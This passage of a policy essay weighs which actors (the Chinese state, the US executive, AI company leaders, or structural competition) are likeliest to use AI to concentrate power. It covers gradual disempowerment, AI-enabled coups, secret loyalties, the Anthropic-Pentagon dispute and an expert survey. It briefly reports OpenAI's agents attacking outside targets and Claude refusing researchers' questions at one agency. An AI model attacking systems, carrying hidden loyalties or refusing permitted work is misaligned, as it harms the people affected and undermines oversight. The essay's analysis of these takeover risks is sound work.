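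A country's membership of a group reveals little about its ranking. India belongs to BRICS but has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Reuters describes China's new AI organisation as a rival to that initiative. Some Indians also criticise dependence on the United States. The politician Shashi Tharoor, for example, writes in a column that India must choose digital sovereignty or submit to a "digital Raj", a reference to British rule. The Indian government's policy looks more like an attempt to get technology from several sources than a judgement that either superpower is safe.

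Countries that joined the Shanghai organisation may have similar motives, since China offers training and shared systems. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), says the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand praised China's contribution to AI governance. Even this summary, written by the host, does not attribute any criticism of the United States to them.

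### Position in the world or type of government?

Amodei judges a country by who governs it and whether anyone inside it can stop them, while the Chinese texts focus on how much other countries depend on it. Under the 2023 initiative, all countries have an equal right to develop AI regardless of their "social system", and *US Hegemony and Its Perils* accuses Washington of protecting its monopoly "in the name of protecting democracy". On that view, Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would be another exclusive group. A ranking by regime type would also be awkward for BRICS, which contains both democracies and autocracies. Its leaders list "democracy" next to "sovereign equality" among their values in the opening of the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), but they seem to mean democracy in relations between countries.

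The best argument for giving weight to dominance is that a democracy's safeguards mostly protect its own people. Brazilians, for example, can't vote in American elections. Amodei's firmest limits on democratic governments concern mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens, which leaves foreigners with less protection. *US Hegemony and Its Perils* cites American surveillance of allied leaders, including Germany's Angela Merkel, to make a similar point. Davidson would answer that many groups share power in the United States and some want good relations with other countries. That gives foreigners some indirect protection, as long as the checks inside the United States survive.

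Based on what each account implies, the table shows whether its author would fear China if China held the position that the United States holds now.

| Account | Who holds the dangerous power | Would China be dangerous in the same position? |
|---|---|---|
| *US Hegemony and Its Perils* | The US government and the companies it supports | Not discussed |
| Cai, in Qiushi | The United States, as the main digital hegemon | Possible under her definition |
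| Hu | Digital oligarchs and the American state | Yes, if it seized other countries' data |
| Chen Jian | Western capitalist powers | No |
| The Fudan article | Whoever controls data, standards and delegated decisions | Yes, by the same means |
| Lula | A few rich owners | Yes, if a few owners controlled AI there |

Chen's answer means that he ranks countries by regime type rather than dominance, with capitalism in the place that Amodei gives to autocracy. A ranking based on dominance would move China up as its companies gained users abroad. The gap between the United States and China already varies by technology. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, thinks the United States has a clear lead in advanced chips, computing infrastructure and the most expensive models, but that Chinese models are attracting users around the world because they cost less.

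### Do these accounts serve Beijing?

The official texts come from a government that Amodei ranks first partly because of its AI surveillance. They also define the problem in a way that suits that government. If the main harm is a loss of national sovereignty, a state that uses AI against its own citizens hardly counts as a danger, and foreigners who object are interfering. The 2023 initiative opposes ethnic discrimination and the illegal collection of personal data, but it leaves each government to make its own laws, so it offers little help to people whose own government collects their data.

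China's support for openness may also depend on its being behind the United States in AI. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it adopts them, China will be restricting AI on security grounds, as it accuses the United States of doing. A country has less to gain from open technology and more to protect as it catches up, so Chinese policy may come to resemble American policy.

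Another weakness of these accounts is that they infer intent from a lead. Amazon didn't sell cloud services to foreign governments in order to rule them, and customers often chose American products because they were better. Export controls are stronger evidence because they are deliberate policy. They show that Washington wants to keep China behind in AI, but the motive could as easily be fear of the Chinese military as a wish to dominate everyone. Aschenbrenner openly wants the United States to have a decisive lead, but he is a private author.

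The theory of hegemony can also explain opposite policies, since refusing to sell chips counts as suppressing China and selling them counts as making China dependent. Defenders could reasonably reply that they object to Washington making the decision in either case, but then a new export rule in either direction can't show whether the theory is right. A better test would be whether the United States uses other countries' dependence to win disputes unrelated to AI, such as those over tax or trade.

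Chinese writers could fairly reply that American texts are open to the same charge of self-interest. Anthropic benefits when Chinese competitors can't buy chips, and Aschenbrenner was raising money for his investment fund. But self-interest doesn't make either side's facts false. American export controls and Chinese surveillance both exist. Self-interest is more likely to affect what an author omits. Anthropic's May 2026 paper omits the danger from AI companies, and Xi's July speech omits that from the Chinese state.

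## Why some accounts refuse to rank actors

Chinese officials blame Washington, Amodei blames Beijing first, and critics of the technology industry blame its owners. Other researchers think that blaming a particular actor misreads the problem. In their view, competition rewards whoever replaces people with AI, so someone will do it and gain power as a result. Stopping one company or president would only change who gains that power.

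Two works make this case at length. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a coup or a sudden jump in AI capability. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies will have no incentive to care about ordinary people once AI can do their work.

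### How people could lose influence without a plot

According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Governments and companies also can't function without people's work, and this influence is less visible but may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, workers would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

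A state depends on its citizens for more than the obedience of soldiers and officials, which Davidson and colleagues stress. It needs their taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and keep the economy healthy. Its soldiers and police come from the population it might want to mistreat, and its judges use discretion in applying the law. AI could take over much of this work and provide much of the tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on anyone plotting to take power, because a government that no longer needs its citizens loses less by ignoring them.

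Drago and Laine, like Davidson and colleagues, compare this to the resource curse. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil provides roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. One explanation is that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. The other is that 30% isn't enough to damage a democracy. If the second explanation is right and nearly all revenue eventually comes from AI, as Hadshar expects, old democracies have little protection.

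Drago and Laine use an imaginary company in 2030 to explain why people would let this happen. An AI system does any task 20% faster and 10% better than the junior staff. It costs $10,000 a year to do one employee's work, a saving of at least 80%, which implies that the employee costs at least $50,000. A company with 1,000 such employees would save at least $40 million a year by replacing them all, and a chief executive who kept them out of kindness would have to compete with rivals who had replaced theirs.

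Drago and Laine expect most companies to move slowly at first. A company stops hiring juniors, then lays off the ones it has during a bad quarter, then does the same to managers, until only the top executives remain. In a few companies, the board might also replace the executives. They admit that this last stage is their most speculative, and that regulation, unions or customers who value human contact could slow the whole process.

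Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure on governments, because a country that keeps people in charge of its army and administration may fall behind one that doesn't. Taxing AI and sharing out the money would help people pay their bills, but it would also give the state leverage over them while they were losing their influence over the state. People might be richer than today and still have little say in anything. In the worst case, they couldn't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems used those resources more profitably.

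All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for physical work, those workers would keep some bargaining power. Hadshar expects that manual workers might gain leverage for a while even without a stall, since AI would do office work first. Citizens could use that period to strengthen their institutions.

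### Three routes to concentrated power

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours is broader than either work and includes people who plot to take power. She describes three routes. People might use AI to seize control of institutions. Some people or companies might become rich enough to influence governments or bypass them. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together to stop it, which she calls epistemic interference.

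Epistemic interference can be deliberate, as when a company trains its AI advisers to favour its interests. It can also happen by accident, because nobody checked whether training had made the advisers biased, or because events move too fast for people to follow. Hadshar thinks epistemic interference is the least studied of the three routes.

The routes also reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to seize power. Whoever seizes a government can enrich himself and control what people hear. People who don't know what is going on can't organise against concentrated wealth or a seizure of power. In the Project Fortress story, the executives gain power through all these routes at once, so it is hard to say which one made them dangerous.

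In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar describes some of the disagreements among the experts she consulted about which route matters most. Some mostly fear deliberate seizures of power, while others fear economic forces that favour a few people who may not be seeking power. Among those who fear a seizure, some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. Some worry only about rule by a handful of people, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands with unchecked power.

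Hadshar hasn't settled on an order. She told 80,000 Hours that Davidson also takes economics and public understanding seriously, but that she thinks they deserve somewhat more attention than he gives them. One reason is that a seizure of power may come at the end of a long and messy process. By then the organisations involved may no longer resemble today's, and a plan to protect the current US government from a coup might be irrelevant.

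The sociologist Michael Mann's theory of power helps explain why a single ranking is hard to produce. Mann distinguishes four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one into another, as a rich donor does by funding a campaign, but only imperfectly. A senior security official may have great political power and an ordinary salary. Applied to AI, the theory gives a different leading candidate for each source.

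| Source of power | Whose cooperation it has needed | Who might gain first from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Workers and customers | Owners of AI companies and datacentres |
| Military | Soldiers and suppliers | Heads of state and commanders |
| Ideological | Teachers, writers and journalists | Companies whose assistants reach the most people |
| Political | Officials, taxpayers and voters | Whoever controls the executive branch |

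The other three kinds of power arguably lead to political power, because a state can tax, arrest and legislate. That would be a reason to rank heads of state first, but also to watch whoever is best placed to convert money or attention into control of a state. That person may not be a head of state.

### The case for refusing

The main reason for refusing is the claim that actors are replaceable. If every chief executive faces the same competition, then personal restraint achieves little, and a list of dangerous executives would not help a government reduce the danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. The claim has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial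 Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Ranking families by their power in 1750 would therefore have been a poor way to predict who held power in 1850.

Drago and Laine's work, by contrast, suggests that it could matter a great deal who holds power. They warn that AI could make today's power structures "permanent and frozen", because talented outsiders would no longer be able to rise. If so, the people at the top when AI replaces labour might stay there.

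Some accounts also refuse to rank actors because the routes to power interact. A president's chance of taking power depends on how rich the AI companies are, how much they depend on him and how well the public understands both. Asking what share of the risk belongs to the president is then like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. This is a good argument against dividing the risk into shares, but one can still ask whose restraint would reduce the risk most.

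There is also no agreed measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose several, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They concede that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a culture serves people. Their measures would track how much influence people in general had lost, so two countries could get the same score even if a dictator held power in one and nobody in particular held it in the other.

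The lack of a measure is a reason for modest confidence, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing to give estimates. Some people who blame no one still give numbers. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His figure is a personal guess, like Davidson's 10% for a coup, and someone willing to guess at one could guess at the other.

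Kulveit and colleagues worry that power will pass to AI systems, in which case even a complete list of presidents and executives would leave out the eventual holder. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that researchers on gradual disempowerment regard the line between human and AI rulers as arbitrary. She partly agrees, and says she draws it to keep the analysis simple.

She also has a tactical reason for caution. Her profile began as an article about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject partly because she had come to care more about other routes, and partly because "coups" seemed more likely to start a political fight. She hopes for a broad coalition against concentrated power, which would be harder to build if one party thought the warnings were aimed at it. So the lack of a ranking in her profile is only weak evidence that she has no view.

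### Laws still need someone to bind

Refusing to name anyone is less of a practical problem for lawmaking than it looks. A law has to say who must obey it, but it can do so by position. A speed limit binds whoever is driving, and a rule on autonomous weapons can bind whoever is president, so legislators don't need to know which president would break it.

Refusing to rank individuals doesn't remove the need to choose which positions to cover first and where inspectors with small budgets should look. The structural view can inform these choices by identifying the organisations under the most pressure to replace people, or the governments most dependent on AI revenue.

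The claim that actors are replaceable also depends on competition. A chief executive with twenty close rivals may have little freedom to keep his staff or refuse a military contract. A chief executive whose company is a year ahead has much more freedom, as does the head of a merged national project. Character therefore matters most when few actors control AI development.

Some of the structural writers' evidence involves identifiable people making deliberate choices. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. Competition gave the companies a motive, but particular companies ran the campaign, and governments could regulate and sue them. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence without any deliberate scheme "by AI systems". That leaves open whether ambitious people would exploit that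 loss, and the tobacco example suggests that they would.

Hadshar raises a further objection in *New 80k problem profile*. She considers an argument that rule by one person is especially bad because a dictator may have peculiar values or never reflect on them, and most of the future's value would then be lost. If that is right, she writes, power grabs look like the most important route, since it is hard for one person to end up in charge without them. Economic drift might leave a few thousand owners and officials with nearly all the power, but one person would probably still have to push the others aside to rule alone.

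Her conclusion is conditional, and she lists the argument among several "galaxy-brained" ones, meaning too clever to trust fully. The part about how one person comes to rule seems sound even if one doubts the rest. It implies that heads of state and company leaders rank first if the feared outcome is a dictator, but that no individual stands out if it is a narrow ruling class. She adds that it may still be best to act early, when a future power grab looks more like the slow erosion of checks and balances.

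Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that, if she had to pick, she would worry more about deliberate actors than structural forces. She thinks powerful people will probably try to concentrate power, because there is a lot to gain and they already act strategically.

### The rankings their remedies imply

Kulveit and colleagues would require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue progressively to pay for human participation. These measures fall mainly on companies that develop or use AI, and governments would have to enforce them. But the paper also warns that governments may stop needing their citizens, so it gives no reason to think governments are safer than companies.

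Kulveit and colleagues don't expect these limits to last. If a country gave up the gains from AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least say. They therefore call for international coordination, and for research on AI delegates that could represent people's interests quickly enough to keep up. They seem to treat competition itself as the main danger, and companies and states as lesser dangers of roughly equal weight.

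Drago and Laine's remedies in *The Intelligence Curse* suggest that they rank any central controller of AI, public or private, as a greater danger than the spread of AI to many users. They want to protect the world against AI catastrophes, put AI in the hands of ordinary users, and bring democratic institutions closer to the people. Their unusual reason for the protection is that it would remove the security threats "that drive calls for centralization". Aschenbrenner uses those threats to argue for one government-led project, and Drago and Laine want to remove the basis for that argument.

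Drago also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, and he discusses its approach to protecting users' privacy in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). As a founder of an AI company, he may find it easier to believe that the answer is to build a different kind of AI, though that doesn't make the remedy wrong.

The remedies in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depend partly on who holds power. One is to spread datacentres and chip production across democratic countries, which implies more trust in democracies than in autocracies. Another is to make it more likely that the people with most power over superintelligence, "such as politicians and AI company CEOs", are responsible and competent, which assumes that different people would behave differently in the same position.

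In the interview, Hadshar adds judges and investigative journalists to the people she would equip with excellent AI. She gives a second example of how restraining one actor can strengthen another. Audits that look for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But a well-meaning company might have hidden a way to switch off its systems if a president misused them, and the audits would remove that too.

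80,000 Hours asked Hadshar whom she would trust if the choice were between letting companies do as they liked and giving the government extreme control. She said there was no robust answer. She thinks people who would prefer Google as world dictator expect it to be more competent, while those who would prefer the US government are thinking of its stronger checks and the fact that it represents voters.

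## How US executive action since 2025 changed the rankings

Hadshar's choice between letting companies do as they liked and giving the government extreme control became a practical question in Washington after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Several writers now put the American executive among the actors most likely to misuse AI. Authors who had already written about AI and power may have reordered their lists, or new writers may have joined the debate. Only reordering would mean that events had changed anyone's mind, because a newcomer may have feared strong presidents for years and found a new reason to.

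### The actions that writers cite

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office to cut federal spending and staff, and Elon Musk led it. According to *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio 2025), DOGE engineers tried to take over the Treasury's payment system and began mining veterans' disability records. The administration also offered federal employees deferred resignation in a "Fork in the Road" email. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) reports that DOGE used Meta's AI model Llama 2 to classify the replies, and that it later asked staff to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was critical.

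Trump widened his control of federal agencies by executive order. In February 2025 he told independent regulators, which Congress had partly shielded from presidential control, to submit their major rules to the White House for review. He also told executive-branch staff to follow his and the attorney general's reading of the law. His AI orders called for systems free of "ideological bias". In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to build a platform for training scientific AI on federal data. In December he called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

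These actions matter to the rankings to different degrees. The order on regulators weakens a check on the president, and Davidson stresses such weakening as a risk factor. The order on state laws weakens another check, but it also benefits AI companies. The Genesis Mission gives the government more AI of its own but leaves the leading companies separate, rather than merging them into the single project that Davidson and colleagues fear.

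### Salvaggio's coup by automation

Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, published his essay on 9 February 2025, about three weeks into Trump's term. He argues that a coup is taking place "cubicle by cubicle", because AI gives officials an excuse to get rid of civil servants. The AI only has to seem a plausible substitute until the staff have gone, taking their knowledge of the institution with them. Whoever writes the chatbot's standing instructions can then decide what the agency does. If the system fails, the government will need the firms that built it, which makes those firms more powerful. He thinks the first sign that the coup was complete would be an automated system taking over Congress's oversight of spending.

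Salvaggio uses "coup" much more broadly than Davidson and colleagues do, and blames an alliance rather than a single office. In this account, Trump, Musk and a technical elite in Silicon Valley all gain from the change. Musk left the government in May 2025 and soon quarrelled with Trump in public, which makes it hard to believe that technology owners were in command. But Salvaggio's point about lost staff doesn't depend on Musk.

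### Rozenshtein's unitary artificial executive

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has a similar fear and argues for it in more detail. Unlike Salvaggio, who thinks the systems are unfit to govern, he thinks they already work well enough to make a president far more powerful. In an October 2025 lecture, he says that none of this requires superintelligence. In the Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, 20 people using AI to analyse video now do what used to take 2,000.

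He describes four ways AI could expand presidential power. AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make emergencies continuous, so surveillance built for one crisis would remain for the next. AI could also let the government enforce every law against everyone. Congress sets harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will pursue only the serious cases, so a government that found every expired visa would punish far more people than legislators intended. A president could use AI to flood the country with personalised messages, because American courts hold that the First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech. Military AI that nobody can fully explain, used in secret programmes, could act before Congress learned of an operation.

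Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism is control over the executive branch. Under the unitary executive theory, which some American lawyers hold, the Constitution gives the president complete control of that branch. In practice, no president could control its nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. An AI trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo against his preferences, and could even generate an opinion for him on matters he had never heard of, such as a wetlands permit.

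That last possibility may not strengthen the president as much as Rozenshtein suggests. If the president has no view on wetlands, the system's answer depends partly on the people who trained it. Rozenshtein proposes that the president could check a sample of decisions, but a small sample could easily miss a bias affecting only a few kinds of case. Unelected aides or a supplier could therefore gain much of the power. DiNapoli (2026), replying to him in Lawfare, also expects a model centred on the Oval Office to change how the government makes decisions and keeps records.

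Rozenshtein concludes that bureaucratic friction, which presidents usually regard as a fault, may protect against tyranny. He suggests that Congress could pass laws requiring its approval before the executive uses highly capable AI, and ending emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them. He admits that a president could veto either law, and that he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies. He ranks by office because the mechanisms would serve any president.

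### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon became the main example for both sides of the debate. Most of the early facts are undisputed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used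 the model and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

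Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights.

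Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter was narrower and applied only to customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The Pentagon also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months.

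### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March, because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She found the government's claim of danger hard to reconcile with its conduct. Hegseth had considered using a law meant for companies essential to national security, and after the ban his department kept negotiating and told Anthropic they were "very close". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

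A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's judgement be reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms, and that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. That agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since fixed the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent, which the Pentagon hadn't found.

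The table sets the two cases side by side.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |
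| Practical result | Permanent injunction against the Pentagon | Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest because the judges interpreted different definitions, but they do disagree about motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy. The majority also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure caused no harm.

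On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. The only argument quoted in Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, is that the case raises no question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, based on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

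### A state coercing a firm, or a firm vetoing a state

Critics of the Pentagon think the government is using its buying power to break Anthropic's resistance. Lin wrote that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, and Segal also thinks the Pentagon meant to intimidate other technology firms. The two uses that Anthropic refused are close to what a would-be dictator needs. If the critics are right, the dispute is a reason to rank the president and his appointees above company leaders.

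The administration's supporters see a private company trying to share command of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. It says a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk, even with no wish to sabotage anything. This argument would rank AI companies higher, and it resembles Davidson and colleagues' worry about executives who control how models are built. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court's majority still thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

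The facts better support the first reading, at least in this case. Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Because the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, the company had little power to veto anything. The Pentagon could have stopped at changing suppliers, and its ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is hard to explain as caution about one model. The second reading would be much stronger if every leading company adopted the same restrictions, because the Pentagon would then have to accept them or build a comparable model itself.

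Even the majority's account of the motive should worry people who fear an executive coup. If the Pentagon acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term, and not because Amodei criticised it, freedom of speech is safer than Lin believed. But a company's power to refuse is the more important check on a president who wants obedient systems, and the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing. Llama offers even less protection because anyone can run it, so Meta couldn't have stopped DOGE from using it on employees' emails.

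### Who changed their mind?

Amodei's essays are the clearest case of one author writing before and after 2025. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition. He also hoped AI could make courts fairer and improve public services. By January 2026, he ranked democracies second among the actors he feared might use AI to take power.

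Amodei's January essay looks like a warning prompted by events, but its timing means he may also have been trying to win a commercial dispute. He published it while he and the Pentagon were negotiating the contract, in emails that ran from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The Pentagon later included the essay in the record it submitted to justify its decision. The restrictions were older than the dispute over them, which suggests that he already held at least part of this view and stated it more forcefully once the government challenged it.

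Amodei kept the Chinese Communist Party in first place. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), his refusal in February, begins with his belief in using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries. He did change his view of how much danger came from those ranked below first place.

There is weaker evidence that national-security writers have changed their rankings. Michael Sobolik, whose 2024 book *Countering China's Great Game* is about defeating Beijing, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in April 2026. So did Saif Khan, who has long argued for restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists their names. But Sobolik could have opposed the blacklisting because it weakens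 an American company against China, so his signature doesn't show that he now fears the president more than Beijing. Segal likewise criticized the Pentagon without changing his advice to stay ahead of China.

Rozenshtein falls between the two groups. He had studied both executive power and technology regulation, but said the two had been largely separate in his work until the lecture. His worry about presidents therefore predates his worry about their use of AI. He has since written with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter on how to keep government AI within the law. Salvaggio's essay, the lawyers' commentary and most of the briefs in the Anthropic case come from people who had not published a ranking before. On this evidence, the American executive rose in the rankings mainly because more people who distrust it began writing about AI, and only slightly because earlier authors reordered their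 lists.

### Lawful policy, or partisan alarm?

Defenders of the administration can point out that much of what it did is legal or probably legal. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld one of the Anthropic designations. Rozenshtein himself says his five mechanisms fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. The Supreme Court has also stressed that only the president and vice-president are elected by the whole nation. On that reasoning, an AI that made three million officials follow the president's wishes would make the government more accountable to voters, and officials who quietly resist him have no mandate to do so.

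Rozenshtein thinks this argument is bad, though it follows from the Court's own reasoning. He replies that legality is the problem, because when a president doesn't need to break the law, courts have nothing to stop and soldiers have no illegal order to refuse. That is a good reason to consider what a power allows as well as who holds it today. It doesn't show that this president intends to abuse the power, and the slow offices that obstruct a would-be autocrat can also obstruct a popular reform.

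The charge of partisanship fits some critics better than others. Salvaggio alleged a coup after three weeks, and his definition is so broad that a lawful budget cut carried out with software might count. Other critics also consider future presidents. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect AI to replace federal workers "in this administration or a future one". Rozenshtein lists presidents of both parties who sought more power, and his proposed limits would apply to presidents of either party.

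The briefs for Anthropic also seem to cross party lines. Retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union all took its side, while AFPI says it filed the only brief for the government. The number of supporters shows that the alarm was broad, but it doesn't settle the law, and Anthropic lost the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that AFPI has since urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat that frontier AI poses to the world. Those statements make it harder for Anthropic to object when the government calls its technology dangerous.

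### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

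Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board is to review whether it has complied. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

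These milestones are aimed at AI that misbehaves, which is understandable after OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets over the summer. They do much less to address people who misuse AI that works properly. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the audit is a weak check on its chief executive. Nothing in the milestones would limit a president who demanded obedient systems for the army or the civil service. Anyone who ranked heads of state and company leaders as the main dangers would probably have wanted Congress to write the rules, because the accord leaves supervision to those two groups.

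The six companies that signed the voluntary promise to the White House did so under some pressure. When Anthropic signed, the Pentagon could still exclude it from defence contracts for refusing an earlier request, and the other five companies had watched that happen.

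## What surveys of experts and the public show

Amodei, Davidson and Aschenbrenner each give the judgement of one person or a small team. In surveys, hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question, so the results can show how widely people share a fear. In most surveys, though, respondents rank risks, and few questions mention an actor who might take power.

### How 272 experts ranked power centralization

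Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, members see the spread of ratings and the reasons people gave, and can change their answers. The hope is that any remaining disagreement is real and doesn't come from misunderstood definitions or deference to famous colleagues. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

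The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and again assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

One of the 24 risks was "power centralization", which means AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or can access powerful systems. The table compares it with the three risks that scored slightly higher on average severity.

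| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
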